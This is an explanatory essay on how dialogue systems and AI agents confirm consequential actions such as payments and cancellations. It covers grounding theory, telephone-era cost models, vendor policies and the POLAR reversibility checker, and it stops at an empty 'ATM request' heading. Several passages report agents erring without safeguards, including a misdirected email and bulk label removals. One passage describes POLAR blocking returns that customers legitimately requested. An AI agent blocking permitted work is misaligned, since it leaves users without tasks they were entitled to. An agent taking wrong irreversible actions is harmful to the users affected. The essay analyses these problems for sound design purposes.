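# Explicit and implicit confirmation before consequential dialogue actions

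## What confirmation is and where its research comes from

Confirmation is the step in which a dialogue system, a program that people use by talking or typing, lets a user accept or correct its interpretation of a request. It matters most before a consequential action, one with effects outside the conversation that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as a payment, a cancellation or a booking. Before such an action, the system can ask outright, mention its interpretation in passing, or go ahead without confirming. Engineers who built telephone systems for travel booking and call routing studied this choice from the 1990s on. They took many of their ideas from psychologists who had recorded how people in ordinary conversation make sure they understand each other.

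### How a telephone system worked

When a caller to one of these systems spoke, a speech recogniser turned the sound into words and produced a confidence score, typically between 0 and 1, as an estimate of how likely its best guess was to be correct. A second component searched the words for slots, the pieces of information a task needs, such as a date, an amount or a payee. The full set of slots for a task makes up a frame. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, trace this design to GUS, a travel-planning program of 1977, and say it dominated industry for more than thirty years. From their example sentence, "Show me morning flights from Boston to San Francisco on Tuesday", a system would extract an origin, a destination, a day and a time of day. A dialogue manager then looked for gaps in the frame and chose the next prompt, such as "What day would you like to leave?".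 Once the frame was full, the system queried its database or made the booking.

This process handles a wrong value the same way as a right one. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a user who asks for an appointment with Chris at 10:30 in room Gates 104, but the system fills in 11:30. The person and room are correct and 11:30 is a valid time, so nothing in the frame looks wrong.

Speech recognition caused most of the errors, and better engineering could reduce but not eliminate them. *Miscommunication and error handling*, a thesis chapter on spoken dialogue systems, gives several reasons. Voices differ with age, anatomy and dialect, and each person's voice varies with stress, health and speed of speech. The telephone line adds noise. When callers use words outside the recogniser's vocabulary, it picks the most likely of the words it does have. Some errors are systematic, such as those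 caused by a wrong entry in the pronunciation dictionary, and disappear once somebody fixes the fault. Most recognition errors are random, and no single repair removes them. Errors also came in runs. In a study by Levow (1998), cited in the chapter, the probability of an error was 0.16 after a correctly recognised utterance and 0.44 after a misrecognised one. Callers tend to repeat the failed words with exaggerated clarity, which helps a human listener but confused many recognisers.

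A recogniser's confidence score usually measured how well one guess compared with the others and left out how probable the sound itself was, so a score of 0.3 did not by itself mean a 30 per cent chance of being right. Designers had to calibrate the scores against recorded calls before they could read them as probabilities.

Two kinds of failure follow, and later work on confirmation distinguishes between them. In a non-understanding, the system detects that it has no usable interpretation, and the user has to repeat the request. In a misunderstanding, the system adopts a wrong interpretation without detecting the error, which may surface several turns later, or never, and can end in a wrong action. Designers can trade one kind of failure for the other by changing the score below which the system discards a guess, since a higher threshold produces more non-understandings and fewer misunderstandings.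 Both can occur in a single sentence, as when the system gets the city wrong and misses the date altogether.

### Grounding: how people do it

People also mishear each other, and they cope by grounding. Linguists and psychologists use this term for the process by which speakers establish that something said has been understood well enough for present purposes. Most dialogue research starts from the account in *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989), which draws on a large corpus of secretly recorded British conversations. Clark and Schaefer argue that a contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, a speaker puts forward an utterance for the other person to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other person gives evidence of having understood it. In one recording, a man asks how much time off Norman gets. His partner says "pardon", he repeats the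 question, and the partner replies "oh, only Friday and Monday". The question counts as asked only once the partner has given that answer and the man has let it stand. If the partner had answered with a sum of money, the man would have learned that his partner had taken "get" to mean pay.

Clark and Schaefer rank the evidence a listener can give, roughly from weakest to strongest:

- continued attention;
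- starting the relevant next contribution, such as an answer;
- an acknowledgement ("uh huh");
- a demonstration of understanding, such as a paraphrase;
- a display, which repeats the speaker's words.

A listener who says "uh huh" only claims to have understood, while one who repeats what was said gives the speaker a chance to correct any misunderstanding. How much evidence of understanding the speaker and listener need depends on what they are doing. For example, callers and operators in directory enquiries repeat telephone numbers digit for digit, but people don't repeat small talk this way.

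*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) explains why speakers don't always ask for the strongest evidence of understanding. Under its principle of least collaborative effort, two speakers try to minimise the work they do together, from the first attempt at saying something to its acceptance. A speaker who chooses words hastily leaves the listener with more questions to ask. In the experiment, two students sat on either side of a screen, each with the same twelve cards showing abstract figures. One student, the director, had to get the other to put the cards in a given order, and each pair did this six times. The listener offered a further detail and asked the director to confirm it ("Okay, kind of standing up?") on 37 per cent of placements in the first round and 2 per cent in the sixth. Directors' own follow-up checks, such as "You've got that one, right?",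 fell from 35 to 5 per cent. By then the pairs had agreed on names for the figures and had much less to check. A misplaced card had no financial consequence, so these figures show how people reduce checking but don't measure how much checking a payment needs.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also observed that a listener can accept an utterance by saying so or by letting the conversation move on. Letting it move on takes little effort but is ambiguous. The listener may have misunderstood without noticing, or may be pretending to understand because admitting confusion is embarrassing and requires another round of talk.

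Theorists disagree about whether silence can ever be enough evidence of understanding. Clark and Schaefer require positive evidence for every contribution. Traum (1994) objected that this evidence is itself a contribution, so it would need further evidence, and so on endlessly. Clark and Schaefer had proposed that each reply needs weaker evidence than the last. In their example, one speaker reads out "F six two", the other repeats it, the first says "yes", and a thank-you ends the exchange. *Miscommunication and error handling* finds it unclear when evidence stops being required, and proposes a compromise in which people sometimes need positive evidence and sometimes accept the absence of an objection, depending on what is at stake. Someone who sends an ordinary email, for example, does not wait for proof that it arrived, only for an error message if it did not. The compromise seems to suit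 machines better, since the most common forms of confirmation differ in whether they require positive evidence or only the absence of an objection.

### The responses open to a system

Suppose a telephone system has asked which month the caller wants to leave, and the recogniser returns "July". The system can respond in four ways, and it can add a fifth wording at the end of the task. The July wordings below follow Janíček's 2008 lecture slides, *Practical Verification Strategies for Dialogue Management*, and the rejection comes from Jurafsky and Martin.

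| Response | Example | What makes "July" stand |
|---|---|---|
| Accept silently | "Which day do you want to leave?" | Nothing; the caller gets no sign of the value |
| Confirm implicitly | "Which day of July do you want to leave?" | The caller does not object |
| Confirm explicitly | "Do you want to leave in July?" | The caller says yes |
| Reject | "I'm sorry, I didn't understand that." | The system discards the value and the caller tries again |
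| Final confirmation | "Denver to New York, 21 July, in the morning. Is that correct?" | One yes covers every value |

Explicit confirmation is a question whose only purpose is to have the user accept or reject the system's understanding. Implicit confirmation states that understanding inside the next question or statement. Janíček remarks that both repeat the user's value aloud, so in a sense both are explicit. They differ in the reply the system needs. After an explicit question, the system waits for positive evidence, and a bare "no" is enough to stop an error. After an implicit confirmation, it treats the lack of an objection as consent, which saves a turn but makes correction harder for the user. Janíček also lists a hybrid, in which the system states the value, adds "In case of error, please correct" and moves on, but he dismisses it as lengthy and unfriendly.

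Final confirmation is one explicit question that covers all collected details just before the system carries out the action. Similarly, *Requesting confirmation*, guidance from the speech-software company Nuance, advises designers to confirm related items as a group instead of confirming each one as it comes in.

In Jurafsky and Martin's textbook scheme, the system chooses among the four immediate responses by comparing the confidence score with three thresholds. It rejects the utterance if the score is below the lowest threshold, confirms explicitly if the score is between the lowest and the middle, confirms implicitly if it is between the middle and the highest, and does not confirm if it is above the highest.

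### From callers to agents

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools or operating a browser. A tool call is a structured request, with named arguments, for another program to do something. Suppose a user types "Cancel my Friday flight and book the Saturday one". The agent looks up the Friday booking, searches for Saturday flights and finds a non-refundable seat for €420. It can then issue one tool call to cancel the Friday booking and another to book the Saturday seat, with the flight, passenger and fare as arguments. The commit is the moment when either call takes effect and the Friday seat is given up or the €420 is spent.

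The arguments of these calls play the same role as slots in telephone systems, and they can be wrong in the same ordinary way. Typing removes the speech recogniser and most of the doubt about which words the user produced, but the agent can still be wrong about what the user meant. The user may have two Friday flights, or may say "the Saturday one" to mean a flight they saw earlier on the airline's website. If the agent finds no Friday booking, that is a non-understanding, and it has an obvious reason to ask. Picking the wrong one of two bookings is a misunderstanding, and the cancellation will go through without an error message.

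People also misunderstand each other for reasons other than mishearing. *Miscommunication and error handling* reports an analysis by Purver (2004) of clarification requests in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English. About 35 per cent concerned the words themselves, about 47 per cent asked what the speaker was saying or asking, and another 14 per cent asked who or what an expression referred to. The last two kinds of problem can still arise when a request is typed.

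### Checking understanding and obtaining permission

Even when an agent understands a request perfectly, it may be that it should not complete it. Suppose a user asks for the Saturday flight without knowing that it costs €420 or that the airline will not refund it. If the agent repeats "Saturday" and the user says "yes", this confirms the day but not that the user wants to spend the money.

Grounding theory covers this difference. Building on Herbert Clark and on Allwood and colleagues, the thesis chapter *Miscommunication and error handling* describes four levels at which communication can fail. The hearer must attend to the speaker (contact), make out the words (perception), grasp what the speaker proposes (understanding) and agree to it (acceptance). Each level depends on those below it. In Clark's own version, in *Using Language* (1996), the top level is likewise the joint project that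 two people take up. The chapter questions whether failure at the top level is miscommunication. If one person suggests a film and the other declines because they have already seen it, the two have still understood each other.

The chapter suggests leaving acceptance out of error handling, which was sensible for a designer of telephone systems. It notes that people normally take an explicit confirmation to concern perception, that is, whether the system caught the right words. Janíček likewise says that practical systems often reduce grounding to verifying the recogniser's output. Jurafsky and Martin's frame for air travel has six slots, for cities, dates and times, and none for a price. The caller would say all six values, so it is natural to ask "did I get that right?" about them. When the agent introduces a fare that the user never mentioned, there is nothing to mishear, but the user has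 yet to agree to the fare.

When the agent presents the fare, it is making an offer in response to the user's request. Clark and Schaefer count an offer among the utterances that call for a particular kind of reply, in this case acceptance or rejection, and a "yes" to an offer commits the user in a way that a "yes" to "did you say Saturday?" does not. Telephone research concentrated on checking questions like the one about Saturday. An agent that spends money needs an answer to its offer as well, which the four-way scheme based on confidence does not cover. A clearly typed request would score very high, so the system would spend the €420 without confirming anything.

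One question can sometimes both check understanding and obtain agreement. Each level depends on those below it, so agreeing to a proposal is also evidence of having understood it. A user who says yes to "Cancel Friday's flight and book Saturday's for €420, non-refundable?" has checked the day and approved the purchase, provided that the user read the question and did not say yes just to move things along. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that listeners can pretend to understand because they want to avoid extra steps, though their experiment did not test this. Evidence of understanding, however, is not evidence of agreement. A yes to "You want to fly on Saturday?" confirms the day but not the fare, the refund terms or the cancellation.

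## Deciding which actions need the user's yes

An agent that cancels one flight and books another may make dozens of tool calls, most of them harmless. If it asked about every call, the user would be quicker doing the job alone. A designer therefore has to decide which calls the agent may simply make and which must wait for an answer. Four questions do most of the sorting:

1. Does the call only read information, or does it change something?
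2. If it changes something, who can undo the change, until when and at what price?
3. Does it bind or reach anyone besides the user?
4. Has the user already authorised exactly this?

### Sorting tool calls

Tool calls that only read data are the easiest to decide on, because a designer can recognise them from the tool's documentation. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a setting that lets users allow ChatGPT to read from a connected account freely but require it to ask before changing anything. However, a lookup can also disclose information. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers whose agents operate a screen, counts both typing sensitive data into a form and opening a web address that contains such data as transmitting it. A flight search that sends two cities and a date is harmless, but one that sends a passport number makes a disclosure that can't be undone.

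Reversibility is usually a matter of degree. The agent may be able to undo a change itself, or the user may have to phone the company and ask for a favour, perhaps before a deadline and for a fee. Before OpenAI released Operator, a browser agent, in January 2025, it ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled everyday tasks. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong recipient, a wrong item in a food order, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and two bulk removals of email labels.

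None of these five errors involved an obviously dangerous tool. The wrong date on a medication reminder is easy to correct, but only until the day the dose is due. Removed email labels are easy to restore if the user has a record of which emails had them. Whether an action needs the user's confirmation therefore depends on the state of the account and the time left to fix a mistake, as well as on the tool.

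The misdirected email also involves another person. Once someone has read a message or a company has accepted an order, the user needs their cooperation to restore the earlier situation. Likewise, OpenAI's reasons for giving an action extra review include that it affects another service, exposes sensitive information, or is difficult to undo.

A system's authority to act depends on what the user has said, so a designer can't determine it from the tool. One user may have approved the exact amount of a payment that would surprise another user.

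As a working rule, a call can go ahead if it only reads and discloses nothing sensitive, or if the user can restore the earlier state in time with little effort or expense. A call that is hard or expensive to reverse, or that commits the user to someone else, needs the user's yes unless their own words already cover both the action and its terms. How hard or expensive a call must be to reverse before it needs confirmation depends on the numerical trade-off between asking and making a mistake.

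### The flight request, call by call

Suppose the user has a single Friday booking, and the airline will hold a Saturday seat free of charge for 24 hours.

| Call | What changes | How to undo it | What the user's request covers | Ask first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search Saturday flights | Nothing | Nothing to undo | The search | No |
| Hold a seat | The airline sets a seat aside | The hold lapses by itself | A free step towards the booking | No |
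| Cancel Friday | The user loses the seat | Buy a new ticket, if seats remain | The cancellation, but no fee or lost fare | Yes, in the same question as the payment |
| Pay for Saturday | The user spends €420 | Impossible, since the fare is non-refundable | A Saturday flight, but not this fare or its terms | Yes |

The answers apply only to these particular calls. If the airline charged €30 for the hold, the hold would also need the user's yes, even though the tool would have the same name.

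The table treats each call separately, which is a weakness. An agent that follows the order of the user's sentence will cancel the Friday flight first. If it then finds that the last Saturday seat has gone, or that the fare has doubled, the user has no flight. Checking each call separately would not reveal the problem, because the user asked for the cancellation and the agent made no improper payment. But the user wanted to give up the Friday flight only in exchange for a Saturday one.

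A safer agent holds the Saturday seat, asks its question, pays, and cancels the Friday ticket last. If the cancellation fails, the user ends up with two tickets, but the agent can usually try again and the user can still travel. Some airlines may offer a single call that moves a reservation to another flight, which avoids this risk if the airline carries out either the whole change or none of it. For every call that is hard to reverse, a designer should also check which later call must succeed to make it worthwhile, and have the agent secure that one first.

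### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published

Operator's instructions contained an early rule of this kind. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, obtained a copy, and the software developer Simon Willison published the passage on confirmations in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*. Under this rule, the agent had to ask before the final step of any task with external side effects, such as a purchase, a deletion, an appointment or a message. The passage continued: "Do not confirm before adding items to a cart, or other intermediate steps." Adding items to a cart doesn't commit the user to buying them, so the agent can wait to ask until just before the purchase. The rule suits a purchase because only the last step commits the user. The flight request has two such steps, and an agent that cancels Friday first could mistake the cancellation for an intermediate step.

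Under OpenAI's current rule, described in *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT should ask before it does anything that may be difficult to undo or that commits the user outside the chat, for example financially or legally. Payments and booking confirmations both count. The rule no longer depends on where in the task the action falls. Access to a website is a separate permission, so a user who lets ChatGPT onto an airline's site has not approved any purchase there.

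For developers who build their own agents, OpenAI's guide sets three levels of user involvement. The user must take over for the last step of a password change and to get past a browser's safety warning. The agent must ask immediately before it deletes data, confirms a financial transaction or submits something on the user's behalf, which would include a cancellation request to an airline. Explicit permission in the original prompt is enough for some lesser actions, such as logging in to a site, uploading a file or accepting a website's own "are you sure?" warning. The agent may therefore accept an airline's cancellation warning without showing it to the traveller, so a designer can't rely on the website to get the traveller's confirmation.

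Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets stricter limits for its browser agent. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* bars Claude from making purchases, creating accounts or permanently deleting anything, whatever the user's settings. An earlier pilot allowed purchases if the user confirmed them, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. For other actions, the user chooses whether Claude asks before each one, runs an automatic safety check and asks only when needed, or goes ahead with neither. Whichever mode the user chooses, Claude needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information.

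Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says that the agent may ask the user to take over to finalise a financial transaction, accept terms of service or create an account. The agent "aims to ask" for confirmation before starting a task, sending a message, modifying the user's data, submitting a web form or scheduling an event. Google's *The new era of browsing* does not specify whether the user will approve a purchase in the chat or complete it personally. Google also holds users responsible for the agent's mistakes, including unexpected purchases.

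| Action | OpenAI: ChatGPT | Anthropic: Claude in Chrome | Google: Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a flight | Asks | Refuses | Asks or hands over |
| Cancel a booking | Asks if it is hard to reverse | Not named; depends on the mode | Asks if it changes data or submits a form |
| Send a message | Asks | Not named; depends on the mode | Asks |
| Delete data permanently | Asks | Refuses | Asks |

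The ChatGPT entries for messages and deletions come from OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, which applies the same requirements as for other browser tasks. All these rules describe what the companies intend, and agents sometimes don't follow them.

All three companies try to keep the agent from paying on its own authority. They differ in whether the user says yes to the agent or completes the purchase personally. Handing the purchase over to the user takes more of their time, but it lets them see the fare and conditions on the airline's own page.

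The Friday cancellation is less well protected. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a classifier, a model that sorts actions into categories, which compares each action with the user's original request and blocks those that don't match. The cancellation matches the request exactly, so Claude might cancel Friday and then stop at the Saturday purchase because of the strict rule about payments. The user would then have to buy a seat that may be gone by evening, the same loss that a careless order of calls can cause. Anthropic might also class a cancellation with a refund as a financial transaction, which Claude would refuse, but Anthropic's published list doesn't settle this.

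### Computing reversibility with POLAR

Most of these rules rely on a language model to judge, in the middle of a task, which actions are hard to reverse. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) moves that judgement into program code. Before the agent makes a call that changes something, POLAR searches for a way to undo the change and blocks the call if it finds none good enough.

A person first has to write down how each tool's effect could be reversed. POLAR recognises five kinds of entry. In the score column, *w* is that person's confidence in the entry, from 0 to 1.

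| What the entry states | Example from an airline | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the effect | None | *w* |
| The tool reverses its own effect while a condition holds | Changing the baggage on a reservation | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| A further call makes up for the effect at a loss | Changing flights and paying the price difference | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| The tool uses something up | Spending a single-use certificate | 0 |
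| The effect leaves the system | Emailing a certificate | 0 |

The airline has no exact inverses, because a new booking after a cancellation gets a new reservation number. When the agent proposes one or more calls, POLAR consults the current database, works backwards from the last call and assembles a sequence π of steps that should restore the earlier state. The sequence scores only as high as its weakest step *u*:

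φ(π) = min φ(*u*), over all steps *u* in π

POLAR blocks the call if it can't complete a sequence or if the score is below 0.80. With full confidence in the entry (*w* = 1), a step that makes up for the effect passes if its loss is at most 0.20. A change fee rated at 0.10 scores 0.90 and passes. A non-refundable ticket has a loss close to 1, so it scores close to 0.

The sequence is a hypothesis, since POLAR neither runs it nor simulates the state after the call. Order also doesn't affect the result, because the formula takes the minimum of two scores. Cancelling Friday before booking Saturday therefore scores no worse than booking Saturday first.

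Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer and the agent handles requests to an airline, a shop or a telecom company. They attempted 150 runs for each model in each domain, with and without POLAR. The figures are mean task rewards, and higher is better.

| Model | Airline, without and with POLAR | Change in retail | Change in telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
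| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 → 0.387 | −0.033 | −0.053 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 → 0.473 | +0.029 | +0.053 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.351 → 0.462 | −0.100 | +0.038 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.370 → 0.478 | −0.026 | 0.000 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.527 → 0.453 | −0.242 | +0.020 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.660 → 0.541 | −0.209 | −0.060 |

POLAR improved 8 of the 18 combinations. On the airline tasks, it helped the four weakest agents, three of which have 8 or 9 billion parameters, and hurt the two strongest, which have 27 and 120 billion. On the retail tasks, results fell for five of the six models. Llama's improved, but the gain disappears when the comparison includes only runs that finished without an error both with and without POLAR. These results give no evidence that a strong agent would benefit, though six models are too few to establish a general effect of size, and all six are far weaker than the best current agents.

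The calls that POLAR blocked help explain the retail losses. It mostly blocked returns, exchanges and order cancellations, because their effects leave the system. With gpt-oss, it blocked returns 150 times. But a customer who asks to send back shoes wants that effect, so blocking the return leaves the task undone.

It is also unclear how much the search for an inverse contributed to the airline gains. In one test with Qwen3 8B, Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses. Since the airline has none, POLAR blocked nearly every change, yet the reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak agent may make so many wrong changes that blocking nearly all changes helps. The rewards don't measure prevented harm, since nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless.

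POLAR also has a variant that asks the user "Do you confirm? (yes/no)" instead of refusing, which is closer to what a booking agent needs. Kang and colleagues withhold its results because their archived records conflict, so it is still unknown whether asking would recover the retail losses. The experiment does show that a reversibility score can't replace checking whether an action is authorized, which Kang and colleagues state their score doesn't measure.

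### Is the original request already consent?

One fair objection is that the user has already asked for both actions, so a confirmation only makes them repeat themselves. The companies partly accept this. OpenAI tells developers to treat instructions the user typed as valid intent, and Anthropic's classifier uses the original request to test whether an action is legitimate.

The objection holds for the two actions and two days the user specified. If there is only one Friday booking, the user's words identify it, even though the agent has to look up its number. If there are two, the agent has chosen between them. It may also have chosen among several Saturday flights. The €420 and the refund terms came from the airline, not the user.

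A request to book a flight authorises some payment, but it leaves the price and ticket terms open. A flexible ticket for €90 would be a very different purchase from a non-refundable one for €420, so the agent should confirm before paying. If the user had written "Book the 9.40 on Saturday, up to €450, non-refundable is fine", the agent could pay without asking. Standing permissions and spending limits extend the same idea to many purchases.

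A designer can apply this test by having the program record the source of each value in a tool call, and of any terms that don't appear in the call, such as refund conditions. A value may come from the user's words, a lookup that those words determine, the agent's own choice or a search result. If a value that the agent chose or found affects what the user pays, receives or gives up, the original request doesn't cover it. OpenAI tells developers that text in a page, document or tool result cannot grant permission, so the airline can't authorize the value either. If the airline's page says that passengers must cancel their old booking to get a fare, the agent needs to ask the user about that condition too.

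POLAR's asking variant can treat a request as consent. It searches the user's last three messages for words such as "yes", "okay" or "please" and approves the call if it finds one. "Please cancel my Friday flight and book the Saturday one" would therefore count as consent to a fare that nobody had mentioned.

OpenAI sometimes has the agent ask for confirmation even when the user has specified everything. In an example from the Operator system card, a user asks the agent to delete all emails under one Gmail label. The agent selects the emails, says it is about to delete them and asks whether to proceed. The user has already authorised the deletion, but that doesn't show that the agent is about to delete the right emails, so the question can only check the agent's selection. That check has some value, because the model without safeguards wrongly removed labels in bulk in two of OpenAI's 100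 test prompts.

The user's request would be enough authority to cancel the Friday flight if there were only one booking, cancelling it cost nothing and the Saturday seat were secure. But the agent has to ask about the €420 anyway, and it can name the Friday booking in the same question with a few more words and no extra turn.

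## Weighing the cost of asking against the cost of a mistake

Few designers need a calculation to decide that an agent should ask before buying a non-refundable €420 ticket. Smaller actions are harder to judge, such as placing a €30 hold on a seat or adding a €12 baggage fee. Asking about each one would prevent some mistakes but take up the user's time. Telephone researchers measured both the time taken by questions and the harm done by mistakes, and worked out when a question was worth asking.

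### What errors cost callers

*Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* (Bohus, 2007) reproduces a call to the CMU Communicator, Carnegie Mellon University's air-travel system. The caller asked to fly to Huntsville, which was not in the system's vocabulary, and the recogniser returned "Seoul". The system confirmed this implicitly: "traveling to Seoul. What day did you need to travel?" The caller objected and named Birmingham instead, but the recogniser garbled the correction and the system took it as a request for an afternoon flight. It soon offered a Korean Airlines flight from Chicago to Seoul.

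In the Communicator recordings, 32 per cent of utterances contained an understanding error, and rates in four other research systems ranged from 25 to 36 per cent. About two thirds of Communicator calls had at least one error. Callers recovered in 60 per cent of those calls. In the rest, 26 per cent of all calls, the conversation broke down and the caller never completed the task. Callers who succeeded also lost time. In a Dutch train timetable service and in TOOT, another research system, callers used about 30 per cent of their utterances to correct mistakes.

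Many people who tried these research systems had no real trip to book. Choularton and Dale (2004), in *User Responses to Speech Recognition Errors*, studied a pilot of a real pizza-ordering line in Australia, with 2,486 calls and 32,728 utterances. The recogniser's output differed from a human transcript in 19.6 per cent of the utterances. In a sample of 176 calls, they followed each error until the conversation recovered or ended. Pizza callers recovered from 58 per cent of errors, compared with 78 per cent in a similar sample of Communicator calls.

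The pizza line's lower figure does not necessarily mean that it handled errors worse. Choularton and Dale point out that its callers could easily switch to a human operator, and that participants in a laboratory test are more inclined to accept a wrong result. A participant who accepts Austin instead of Boston loses nothing, but a real traveller would persist or hang up. A transfer gets the caller a pizza but takes up an employee's time, so a company that counts only completed orders will underestimate what its errors cost.

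In both samples, recovery most often took two turns. When recovery was quick, the system had typically signalled immediately that something might be wrong.

### Accepting a wrong value or rejecting a right one

A system that is unsure of what it recognised can use a wrong value (a false acceptance) or discard a right one and make the caller repeat it (a false rejection). In *Modeling the Cost of Misunderstandings in the CMU Communicator Dialog System* (2001), Dan Bohus and Alexander Rudnicky estimated how much each mistake affected efficiency, which they measured as the number of correct values the system gained per turn minus the number of wrong ones. They counted both kinds of mistake in 134 calls and used linear regression to relate the counts to efficiency.

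Bohus and Rudnicky found that accepting a wrong value did about 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting a correct utterance. Their first estimate showed almost equal harm from the two mistakes, but it included many false acceptances that contained no usable value and so put nothing wrong into the system.

*Modeling the Cost of Misunderstandings in the CMU Communicator Dialog System* reports that the two kinds of error traded off equally over a wide range of thresholds. Making the system stricter or more lenient hardly changed its efficiency, although the ratio above seems to favour a system that rejects uncertain input. This is probably because callers could easily overwrite a wrong value. When a mistake is this easy to repair, extra caution gains little, even if the mistake is somewhat worse than a needless repetition.

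Bohus's thesis compares the effects of misunderstandings and non-understandings on whether callers completed their task. Its first data set came from RoomLine, a telephone system for booking conference rooms. Bohus fitted this equation to 411 calls:

log(P(success) / P(failure)) = 3.79 − 11.28 × *M* − 4.36 × *N*

*M* is the share of the caller's turns that the system misunderstood, and *N* is the share that it flagged as not understood. If both are 10 per cent, the equation gives a 90 per cent chance of success. Raising *N* to 20 per cent lowers this to 86 per cent, while raising *M* to 20 per cent instead lowers it to 75 per cent.

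In Let's Go! Public, a bus information line in Pittsburgh, the two kinds of error had roughly equal effects. Bohus suggests that this is because the system explicitly confirmed every value it obtained, so callers could correct a misunderstanding before it did further damage. RoomLine did not always ask, so its misunderstandings could last longer. This is plausible, but the comparison can't prove it. Let's Go! callers often phoned from noisy streets, and only 56 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 81 per cent in RoomLine. Both equations also describe correlations, so they don't show how much success would rise if a designer removed some of the errors.

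### Costs that change with the question

The same kind of error can do little harm at one point in a conversation and serious harm at another. *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005) therefore proposes a separate rejection threshold for each dialogue state, meaning each point where the system waits for a particular kind of answer.

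Bohus's thesis describes the method in detail, again using RoomLine. 46 people each followed up to ten booking scenarios, producing 449 calls and 8,278 user turns. RoomLine had 71 dialogue states, too many to estimate separately from so few calls, so Bohus sorted them into three groups by type of question. For each group, a regression estimated how much a correct or a wrong value changed the log odds of success. He then simulated different thresholds, counted the correct and wrong values each would have accepted, and picked the threshold with the best overall effect.

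| Type of question | Effect of correct values | Effect of wrong values | Best rejection threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, such as "How may I help you?" | +0.58 | −0.37 | 0 |
| Yes or no | +3.39 | −0.62 | 0 |
| Specific, such as a start time | +2.53 | −3.56 | 0.61 |

During the experiment, RoomLine used a threshold of 0.3 for every question. The results suggest that it should have accepted everything after an open question and been much stricter about dates, times and room sizes. These specific values were the only group in which a wrong value did more harm than a correct one did good. The harm from wrong values in the other two groups is uncertain, since neither estimate differed significantly from zero.

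Bohus projected that the new thresholds would raise task success from 82.75 to 87.16 per cent, but he did not try them with callers. Different thresholds might have changed how people spoke to the system, and therefore the costs.

A single confidence threshold for all of an agent's tool calls would likewise ignore the difference between a flight search and a €420 booking.

### Skantze's expected-cost model

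These thresholds only decide between accepting and rejecting. They leave out the option of asking, which has a cost of its own. Paek and Horvitz (2003), whose work is summarised by Skantze (2007), in *Making grounding decisions*, treated all the possible responses as a single decision under uncertainty. For each response *a*, the system considers every state *h* the world might be in, multiplies the usefulness of the response in that state by the state's probability, and adds up the results:

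EU(*a*) = Σ P(*h*) × Utility(*a*, *h*)

Paek and Horvitz's system chooses the response with the highest expected utility, but people had to set the utilities by hand. Skantze estimated costs from recorded conversations and had the system choose the response with the lowest expected cost, which is the same rule with the sign reversed.

His recordings came from HIGGINS, a system that guides pedestrians through a virtual city. Sixteen native Swedish speakers used it and produced 2,007 utterances. HIGGINS had no access to the user's position, so it inferred it from descriptions such as "I can see a red building".

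Skantze measured the effort of a confirmation and the consequences of a mistake in the same unit, the number of syllables spoken by the user and the system together. His thesis chapter, also called *Making grounding decisions*, checks this choice by comparing how well syllables, time, words and utterances correlate with users' satisfaction ratings on a scale from 0 to 6. All four correlated fairly well, and syllables did best, accounting for about 62 per cent of the variation. Skantze takes this as a rough indication that efficiency matters to users.

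Let *p* be the probability that the system recognised a value correctly. The expected costs of the four responses are then:

| Response | Expected cost in syllables |
|---|---|
| Accept silently | (1 − *p*) × *M* |
| Confirm implicitly | *p* × *I*₁ + (1 − *p*) × (*I*₀ + *f* × *M*) |
| Confirm explicitly | *p* × (*E*₁ + *g* × *R*) + (1 − *p*) × *E*₀ |
| Reject | *p* × *R* |

Here *M* is the number of extra syllables a misunderstanding adds, and *R* is the number needed to replace a correct value the system discarded. *I* and *E* are the numbers of syllables spent on implicit and explicit confirmation, respectively, including any reply. The subscript is 1 when the value is correct and 0 when it is wrong.

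The remaining two terms, *f* and *g*, measure how often confirmations fail. When HIGGINS implicitly confirmed a wrong value, users did not object 82 per cent of the time (*f* = 0.82). When it explicitly confirmed a correct value, users failed to say yes 33 per cent of the time (*g* = 0.33), and HIGGINS then dropped the value. Skantze thinks both rates were high partly because the system used short fragments such as "Red?", which users often did not recognise as confirmations.

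The costs of a misunderstanding and of a rejection depend on how much information the value carries. When the user mentions a landmark, HIGGINS rules out every position from which that landmark would not be visible. A mailbox ruled out 78.2 per cent of the possible positions and a two-storey building only 11.8 per cent. If *c* is the share ruled out, Skantze estimates the two costs as:

*M* = 97.0 × *c*

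*R* = 15.0 × log(1 − *c*) / log(1 − 0.336)

Finding the user's position from scratch took 97.0 syllables on average. Each useful detail that the system accepted took 15.0 syllables and ruled out an average of 33.6 per cent of the positions. For the mailbox, this gives about 76 syllables for a misunderstanding and 56 for a wrongful rejection. For the two-storey building, the figures are 11 and 5.

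Skantze graphs the resulting thresholds, and the values given here come from solving his equations. HIGGINS should reject "mailbox" if the probability that it is correct is below about 0.11, confirm it explicitly up to 0.76, confirm it implicitly up to 0.83 and accept it silently above that. It should never confirm the number of storeys, but accept it above about 0.71 and reject it below that, because replacing this detail takes hardly more effort than checking it.

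### The ATM request

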